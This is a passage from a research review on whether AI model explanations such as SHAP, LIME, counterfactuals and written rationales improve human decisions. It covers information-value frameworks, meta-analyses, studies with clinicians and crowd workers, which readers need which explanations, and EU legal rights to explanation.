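| Only the 10% group | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first doctor already uses the shadow well, so an explanation can only leave her performance unchanged or make it worse. The second ignores the shadow, and an explanation that gets her to use it can improve her performance by up to 0.1. The third and fourth do worse than someone who knows nothing about the individual patient, so the behavioural value for them could exceed the theoretic value.

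The fourth doctor also shows a limitation of the human-complementary value. She has the rule backwards, but anyone who noticed this could work out from her decisions which group each patient belongs to. Her decisions therefore count as containing all the information, and the value is zero, even though she has the most to gain. The measure detects information that people fail to use, but it can miss information that they use wrongly. A researcher who relied on it alone might overlook the people who most need help.

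Oddly, the theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation, a feature that Guo and colleagues acknowledge and defend. In the biopsy example, a SHAP chart, a saliency map and a random highlight all have a theoretic value of 0.1. The value is meant for screening tasks. If it is small, even a perfect explanation could do little for a person who already takes the best fixed action, and researchers could learn nothing about the explanation method from a disappointing experiment. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues also compute $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, the ideal decision-maker's gain from the explanation alone. The method that ranks highest on this measure may not be the one that helps people most.

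The paper's medical example uses chest X-rays from a large hospital database. Without information, doing nothing again scores 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of that score. Explanations that showed a similar case carried more information on their own than LIME or SHAP did, but all four kinds fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray itself.

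These figures demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about doctors. The biopsy is a stand-in, since the disease is cardiac dysfunction and two blood tests determine who has it. The utility of 0.5 is arbitrary. The human baseline consists of biopsy decisions that a rule-based program derived from radiology reports, not decisions that doctors made. The ideal score is also an estimate. Because every X-ray is different, a program could learn the outcome for each one and appear perfect without learning anything general. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images and checking the score on images not used in the estimate.

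The same paper uses house prices to measure how much information people leave unused. Knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal estimator's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the estimator already had people's own price guesses, adding those facts reduced its error by 9 points, so the guesses already contained much of the same information.

People can leave far more unused than that. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had tried to spot deepfake videos for a study published in 2022. Without a model's help, their decisions contained about 15% of the available information value, while the model's predictions contained about 65%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions still contained only 30%. A flickering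 face was one clue they underused. The analysis counted only seven hand-labelled features of each video and the human and model judgements as available information, so the true amount left unused could be larger.

All of these values depend on a utility that is taken as given. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. The explanation would then have lowered her score under the framework, but she may have acted well by her own values. Guo and colleagues accept that their approach is poorly suited to decisions where the utility is in doubt.

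### What the person has to know already

The ideal doctor gains nothing from an explanation because she knows everything about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar result for someone who knows nothing about it.

A person may want to know three things about a case: the right answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. An explanation that comes only from the model can help her guess the model's answer. Once she can see that answer, the explanation can't help her judge whether it is right unless she already has some belief about how the inputs relate to the right answer. This argument assumes that the model has already given its best prediction, so the explanation contains no further evidence that would improve it.

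They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news stories by topic without understanding human language. The model labels a story as sport and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with this category, but can't judge whether the connection makes sense, which a person who reads English could do immediately.

The result seems slightly too strong, because the total of the scores in a SHAP chart can show that the output only just crossed the threshold for "sport". An alien who knew that narrow margins tend to go with mistakes could use this without understanding any of the words. But a confidence score would give it the same information more simply.

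An explanation can help people notice a possible model error if they have intuitions about which inputs should matter (relevance) or how those inputs should affect the prediction (mechanism). For example, a doctor may distrust a network's prediction after seeing that it relied on the edge of the film, which should be irrelevant. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated, a reader who believes that education reduces reoffending will suspect an error in the mechanism.

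Intuitions can also be wrong. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, models treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The fakes came from crowd workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a visit tend to leave out specifics such as the street. A reader who trusted her intuition would reject this good clue because it looks absurd. Chen and colleagues hope such explanations might teach people something new, and suggest also showing how often the model is right when it relies on the word. That figure would give the reader information about the state, which highlighting the word alone does not.

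They also ran an experiment with 242 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from that person's age and education. A made-up model supplied a prediction and highlighted one of the two features. 106 participants saw the features labeled only as "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuition. This group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others.

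The second figure is close to what people would get by ignoring the model, because the researchers had designed half of the predictions to contradict common sense. The effect of the explanation is clearer among the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. They agreed with a sensible prediction 90.7% of the time when the model highlighted education and 83.6% of the time when it highlighted age. So a poor reason made people slightly less likely to agree with an answer they would probably have given anyway. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show that anyone's decisions improved.

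Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people think aloud as they predicted incomes and guessed occupations from biographies. The participants overrode the model for three reasons: they felt sure of a different answer, they thought the explanation cited poor evidence, or they suspected the model couldn't handle the case. Feature attributions led them to accept more of the model's wrong answers, while seeing two similar training cases with their true labels led them to accept fewer. Most participants worked with machine learning, so they may have been better than other users at guessing where a model would fail.

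### Does the person have to be able to check the answer?

Intuition about the model's reasons is an indirect way to find out whether its answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it lets a person verify the answer. Its standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone.

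Fok and Weld's best example is a maze. A model is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. Finding a route takes a long search, but following the line with a finger takes seconds. If the line runs through a wall, the person knows to solve the maze herself. How the model found the route makes no difference, so they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

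Even a very inaccurate model can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model picks the right category out of 1,000 only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept those correct answers and solve the remaining cases herself, which raises her accuracy to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$.

Feature attributions seldom allow this. A model may call a hostile film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The highlights look sensible because the review does contain that praise. A model may also be right for a bad reason, as one probably was on Zech's scan, so spotting the flaw doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

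In a table of 29 experimental tasks, Fok and Weld judge that explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five. All five produced complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not, and in the remaining three, the predictions and confidence scores produced it without any explanation. But Fok and Weld could already see the experiments' results when they made these judgements, and knowing that an explanation had worked might make someone readier to judge that it allowed verification.

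Guo and colleagues object that verifiability is too strict a requirement. They take it to mean that an explanation must contain information about the state, such as the chance that the prediction is correct. They argue that people can benefit from an explanation without such information if the explanation connects with sound knowledge they already have.

This reading is narrower than Fok and Weld's examples. The maze already contains the route, so an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from seeing it drawn. By the logic of Proposition 1, the maze is a case of unlocking, like the highlighted shadow. Fok and Weld also allow for degrees of verification and expect that a line covering 90% of the route would still help.

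The biopsy example does support the objection in one respect. Nobody can verify from the shadow that a patient is sick, since 30% of the patients in the high-risk group are healthy. But highlighting the shadow could still take the doctor who ignored it from 0.5 to 0.6. An explanation can therefore improve someone's decisions even when it doesn't allow verification.

It may still be necessary, or nearly so, for complementary performance. A model that used the shadow correctly would score 0.6 without the doctor, so the highlight would only bring her up to the model's score. To do better than the model, she would have to recognise which of its recommendations were mistaken, perhaps by using information about the patient that the model didn't have. Chen, Feng and colleagues think intuition can sometimes reveal such mistakes. Fok and Weld agree, but reply that on most tasks intuition hasn't been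 enough to beat the model.

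## Do model explanations improve people's decisions?

On average, explanations improve people's decisions slightly, and much less than the model's answer does. The evidence comes from experiments that estimate what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of an explanation. Explanations clearly helped in some cases and did harm in others, and much of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in what the researchers compared and measured.

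### The average effect

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several conditions or scored people in several ways, so they yielded 370 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite the analysis as covering 370 studies.

Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People working with a model scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or model, did better alone, so there was no complementary performance on average.

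People saw an explanation in 142 of the 370 comparisons. Their gain over people working alone was 0.62, compared with 0.65 in the comparisons without explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant. This test is indirect because the two sets of results often came from different experiments with different tasks and models. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could have hidden a real benefit.

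A better test compares a group that sees only the model's answer with a group that also sees an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments of this kind from 27 articles about classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be a gain of a little over one percentage point.

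Even this figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as assigning people to groups by an unclear method or dropping many participants from the analysis. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

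Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions added 0.11 and similar examples added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the confidence interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Haag explains the mixed results with cognitive fit theory, which holds that a display helps when its form suits the mental work a task requires. That is plausible, but the pooled studies did not measure fit, so the analysis can't test it.

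A more recent analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is more favorable to explanations. They had AI agents find, screen and read experiments on generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But because the baseline was people with no AI, the explanations may not have caused the difference. The AIs that gave them may also have been more accurate, or the experimenters may have given those AIs more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors besides explanations without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the results as hypotheses for future experiments. The combinations of people and generative AI still scored 0.35 below the better of the two alone.

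Haag's estimate is more relevant to a designer who already has a model and is deciding whether to add explanations. It suggests expecting very little benefit by default, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit on a particular task.

### Two experiments on reading reviews

Two well-known experiments asked people to classify reviews with a model's help and reached opposite results. In 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether book and beer reviews were favourable. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data from both and calculated how many percentage points of accuracy each explanation added.

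| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | LIME highlights | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the model's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
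| Book reviews | Reasons written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the model's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The 2021 experiment also tested a fourth kind of explanation, which switched between giving reasons for one answer and giving reasons for both. It changed accuracy by at most one point.

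The most obvious difference is how well people could do the task without help. Unaided, they identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, barely better than chance, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Guo and colleagues estimate that people's own decisions contained only about a fifth of the information value available in the hotel reviews, which left plenty for some kind of help to add. By contrast, most people can tell from a beer review whether the writer liked the beer. When Guo and colleagues gave an ideal decision-maker people's own judgements of the book and beer reviews, adding the explanations hardly improved its score.

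They argue that a researcher could have predicted the second result by first testing a few people without explanations. They already knew the results of both experiments, so this is not strictly a prediction, and the experiments also differed in other ways. An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same interface and the same model accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. People improved more on the hotel reviews, by 14 points against 9, but they beat the model only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the model.

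### What the random highlights imply

The random highlights in the hotel experiment contained no information about the review or the model, yet they added seven points. LIME's highlights added only three points more, and the two confidence intervals overlap. So at most about a third of LIME's apparent benefit came from picking out the right words.

The likeliest reason is that highlighting of any kind made people more willing to accept the model's answer. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $A$ the share of its right answers that people accept, and $R$ the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Their accuracy is

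$$pA + (1-p)R$$

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. If people become more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, so that $A$ rises by $x$ and $R$ falls by $x$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)x$. This is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is right in 85% of cases, accepting ten more answers in every hundred would raise accuracy by seven percentage points, even if people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

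*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured $A$ and $R$ separately. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice that they corrected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply that explanations would raise accuracy by about three percentage points if the advice were right 80% of the time, and lower it if the advice were right less than a third of the time. The paper cautions against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

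Getting people to accept more of a model's answers still helps when the model is better than the person. But a designer could try to do this more simply and honestly, for example by telling users how often the model is right. The benefit also depends on the model staying accurate. If the model started to fail, the same highlights would lead people to accept more wrong answers, and many people hope explanations will prevent that kind of overreliance. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of seeing any highlights at all. Adding a group that sees random highlights, like the placebo group in a drug trial, makes this possible.

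### Doctors

Explanations have had mixed effects on doctors' performance, even though doctors know far more about their task than a crowd worker knows about fake reviews and should be better placed to notice a bad reason. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

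In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, one of the more encouraging studies, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with a model's predictions alone and with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of other lesions they correctly cleared, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of them did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Explanations may therefore have hindered about a quarter of the doctors despite the average gain, though some of the changes in individual scores must be due to chance.

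Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, which removes differences between people from the comparison, but practice in one phase can carry over into the next. Haag excluded such designs from the pooled analysis for this reason.

Another experiment with expert dermatologists found no such gain. *Beyond AI advice* re-analysed its data and reports that the doctors were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. The paper also tested having the doctor and the model judge each case independently and combining their judgements with a rule, which raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. This method did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 conditions from four datasets. It did worse on the deceptive hotel reviews, where people's independent judgements were right only 51% of the time and so could add little.

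The medical imaging review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, which seems to contradict the findings above. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help, and the help often included the model's prediction as well as the explanation. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included saliency maps. That result is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole system, but it doesn't show what the maps contributed.

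The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison. In Haag's analysis, people given predictions with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people given predictions alone. Quoting the first figure as the effect of explanations would exaggerate it almost sixfold.

One weakness of counting studies as successes and failures is that a large, careful trial counts no more than a small one. The counts also don't show whether explanations help when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs to be on guard. The 2026 review offers a little evidence on this from two studies in which clinicians trusted a system less after it explained incorrect advice. That is the right reaction, but a lower rating on a trust questionnaire doesn't show that a clinician would correct the diagnosis.

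### Confidence, trust and other substitutes for performance

Many experiments never measure whether people make better decisions. In some, researchers ask participants whether they trust the system or find its explanations clear. In others, participants do a proxy task, a simpler substitute for the real one, such as predicting the model's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues objected to both methods in a 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

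A proxy task could mislead. Someone who has learned that the husky classifier reacts to snow can predict its answers very well but is no better at identifying the animals. Using proxy tasks is also common. Haag read 444 reports in full while looking for experiments to pool, and excluded 101 because they didn't measure how well people performed the task and another 15 because they asked people to predict the model's output.

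Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observed the gap between confidence and performance in a single experiment. They gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each person answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a heatmap or a paragraph written by a language model.

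| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate but left their confidence roughly unchanged. The explanation raised their confidence, with roughly no change in accuracy. A researcher who measured only confidence would have wrongly credited the explanation with the improvement in accuracy.

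This study was small, and people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again. So Cohen and colleagues ran a second study with 100 people, where each person saw only one kind of help from the start. People with no help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those shown the model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or the model's probabilities for each possible answer made no statistically significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

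### How often the model is wrong

Researchers also choose how often participants see the model give a wrong answer, which can determine which kind of help looks best. In the second puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues picked the puzzles so that the model was right on six out of ten. People who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones, while people who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%.

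Putting these rates into the formula for accuracy gives 57.0% for written explanations and 60.5% for probabilities. If the model had been right on nine puzzles out of ten and people had behaved the same way, written explanations would have come out ahead, 77.4% to 72.0%. Written explanations give higher accuracy once the model is right more than about 72% of the time.

These numbers are only an illustration. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance, and people who saw fewer errors would probably have trusted the model more. But the calculation shows why two sound experiments could rank the same kinds of help in opposite orders. Experimenters have good reason to include many errors, because otherwise they would learn little about how people handle them. But to predict what will happen when the model is deployed, they have to weight the results by how often it will be wrong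 and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, but accuracy counts each as one error.

### Where explanations helped

In their third study, Cohen and colleagues replaced the visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. This time, explanations written by a language model made a large difference.

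| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Unlike the random highlights, these explanations can't have worked just by making people more compliant. That would have raised the first column and lowered the second, but both rose because people accepted more of the model's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also scored higher than the model, which got 60%. The study can't strictly establish complementary performance because it had no group working without the model, but people who scored 48.5% when they could see the model's answer would be unlikely to reach 72.5% without it.

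A probable reason is that a reader can check a written argument about a logic question against the passage in the question, while a paragraph about a pattern of shapes is harder to compare with the picture. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the form of help should match the task. Their results support this, but each group contained only 20 people. Even with the best explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong answers. It is also unclear why the experts' explanations helped so much less.

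Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied a different way of making a model's reasons easy to check. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which features from a short list are present. These are features people can recognise, such as a striped chest on a bird. The model then computes its answer from those features alone, which makes the explanation faithful in one important respect. A user who sees that the model has missed the stripes can switch that feature on, and the model updates its answer.

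The researchers tested such models on two tasks with 705 people. One group sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, with features such as time pressure or a request for a reply. The others told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
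| Answer and features that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

The features did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the answer alone on either task, but some results suggest they helped. When the model misjudged an email, people who could see the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. With the sparrows, people who saw the answer and the features did significantly better than people who had no help, but people who saw only the answer did not.

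About a third of the people given switches to change the features never used them. The strongest result comes from excluding this group, which raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%. That is significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer, though only just (p = 0.049). Participants also used the switches sensibly, changing 33% of the features the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right.

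People who choose to use a tool may be more careful than those who don't, and careful people would do better even without it. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the same kind of person made no difference with the emails. That only partly answers the concern, since care may help more with sparrows, where a person can look at the chest again, than with emails, where whether a message conveys time pressure is a matter of opinion. A firmer test would assign some people to use the switches on every item.

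People who used the switches were more accurate on the sparrows than people who saw only the system's answers. But switch users gave the system a lower rating when asked whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen it miss some stripes. A company that chose between the two designs by asking users which system seemed more capable would have picked the less helpful one.

Bogani and colleagues recommend concept bottleneck models for tasks that users find difficult and whose features are easy to see. The sparrow task met both conditions, but the benefit may have a simpler explanation. Most people don't know how a Le Conte's sparrow differs from a Savannah sparrow, and the list of features showed them where to look. A printed checklist could do that without any model. No group in the study received the list without the model's readings, so we can't tell how much people gained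 from seeing what the model had detected and how much from learning which parts of the bird to examine.

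## Who is the explanation for, and do different readers need different ones?

The value of an explanation depends on what its reader has to do. A checklist of sparrow features may help a beginner tell two species apart, but an experienced birdwatcher has no use for it. A developer trying to find out why a model keeps missing the striped chest needs the model's own readings, which the checklist leaves out.

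Four kinds of reader come up most often. A developer has to fix the model, an auditor has to judge whether it is acceptable, a decision-maker has to act on a case, and an affected person has to accept or contest the decision. For Zech's pneumonia network, they might ask the following questions.

| Reader | Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the score depend on the edge of the film? | Scores for the same films with the edges cropped |
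| Auditor | Does the network work as well at other hospitals? | Error rates for each hospital and group of patients |
| Doctor | Does this patient have pneumonia? | An earlier film, the symptoms, the chance that the score is right |
| Patient | Did the hospital treat me on the basis of correct facts? | The facts it used, who made the decision, how to appeal |

A saliency map is most relevant to the developer's question, and even there it mainly suggests what to test. The other questions are about error rates, a patient's lungs and a hospital's procedures.

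*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is interpretable. But a reader's role doesn't fully determine what she needs. Harini Suresh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people in any role may want to check a model for bias, so the researchers describe readers by their knowledge and goals. A radiologist is a decision-maker when she uses a model to read a patient's scan, but closer to an auditor when her hospital asks her whether to buy the model.

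### MYCIN and the medical students

Even a faithful explanation can suit one reader and fail another. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the user could type WHY to see the rule that required it. The user could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules MYCIN used to reach its conclusions.

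William Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules, and described the difficulties in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can discolour the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, but a student needs it because she may one day treat a child whose infection is dangerous enough to justify the risk of discoloured teeth.

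Another rule, about meningitis in alcoholics, checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. In a trace, the patient's age looked like one more piece of medical evidence. The people who wrote the rule knew why the condition was there, so they could find a fault from a trace, but a student could easily draw the wrong lesson from the same trace.

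Clancey also found that people who had not written the rules had trouble modifying them. So for the traces to be useful, even a developer had to know the reasoning that the rules left out.

### What people ask for

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which properties an explanation should have for different purposes. They surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience, whom they treated as end users. Each person imagined using an AI application for several purposes, including making decisions with its help and auditing it. For each purpose, they rated the importance of 12 properties from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for six of the properties.

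| Property | Experts, decision | Experts, audit | End users, decision | End users, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.78 |
| Complete | 3.11 | 4.37 | 3.59 | 4.19 |
| Conveys the AI's uncertainty | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.38 | 4.12 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 3.49 | 4.19 | 3.72 |
| Helps with what to do next | 3.91 | 3.06 | 4.03 | 3.66 |
| Gives new or surprising information | 3.20 | 2.37 | 3.16 | 3.12 |

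Completeness changed the most in the experts' rankings, from last of 12 properties for making a decision to third for auditing. An explanation is complete if it covers everything the AI uses, or if it helps people understand many of the AI's recommendations and not just one. The difference in ranking makes sense, because an auditor who sees only part of a system may miss the part that breaks the law, while a doctor with one patient can ignore whatever doesn't affect that patient.

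The same people rated every purpose, so the differences between purposes can't come from asking different people. Experts and end users adjusted their ratings in broadly similar ways when the purpose changed, but they disagreed about some properties overall. End users cared more than experts about having explanations tailored to their needs and preferences.

One result goes against the idea that decision-makers need something other than a description of the model. Both groups rated faithfulness above 4 for making decisions, and it was the highest-rated property across all purposes. But the participants were rating definitions, not using explanations to make decisions, and few people would say they don't mind being misled about how an AI works. Participants also rated new information near the bottom, although someone who already uses the available information well can benefit only from new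 information. Liao and colleagues warn that people's opinions may not match their behavior when they use an explanation.

The sample also limits what the survey can establish. The experts considered five applications, from loans to medical diagnosis, and their ratings did not differ significantly across applications. But there were only about seven experts per application, so the survey was likely to detect only a large difference. The end users considered only investment.

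In *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users were more interested in practical information than in technical details of the system. They wanted to know when to trust an identification, how to take photographs the app could identify more easily, and how to get better at recognising birds themselves. Telling a user that the bird's tail is out of view would help her take a better photograph, while highlighting the pixels that influenced the answer would do little. That advice is partly about the model, since it concerns what the model needs in order to work.

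In *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study by Greta Warren and colleagues, professional fact-checkers asked for explanations that trace how a system reached its verdict, point to specific evidence, and make uncertainty and missing information clear. Unlike birdwatchers, who rarely have to justify an identification, fact-checkers have to defend published verdicts to readers who may be hostile, so they need sources they can check and cite.

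Neither group is typical of the people who have used explanations in practice. In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organisations and reported that the main users were machine-learning engineers, who mostly used explanations to debug models. People affected by the models seldom received any. More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed both conference papers and practitioners, and concluded that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them.

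This history may help explain why many explanation tools seem poorly suited to doctors and loan applicants. Celino (2020) warns in *Who is this Explanation for?* that explanations designed by computer scientists may stay too close to the model for other people to understand. In Celino's example of a spam filter, the owner of the inbox can understand a list of suspicious words but not the numerical representations the filter computes from them. But even the list is more useful to an engineer than to the owner, who mostly wants to know whether she is about to lose a message she needs.

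### People who want to contest a decision

An affected person usually receives an explanation after someone else has made the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so knowing it didn't help her understand or challenge the refusal.

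The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as case C-203/22. On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the automated decision and challenge it.

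The judgment requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

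The court also suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In Haag's pooled experiments, people classified cases slightly less accurately with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation. But a customer who learns that she would have got the contract if not for a missed payment in 2023 can check whether she missed it. If she didn't, she has grounds for a complaint, whether or not the explanation would help anyone else judge her credit.

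An explanation can therefore help an affected person take a further step. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, describes explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. The ruling doesn't establish that such explanations make wrong decisions easier to overturn, and showing that would take a study of real complaints.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right, to have an organisation explain the AI's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken" (as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*). It applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover more than the model, so if a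 bank employee rejected an application partly because of an AI score and partly because of a missing payslip, the bank should tell the applicant about both.

It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the rules on high-risk systems, namely sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply to the systems that Article 86 covers from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 itself is outside the postponed sections, among the remedies in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*).

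On a literal reading, then, the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system until December 2027. A court may have to settle this. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect anyway, because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. It could still matter where a person makes the final decision with an AI's help, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions.

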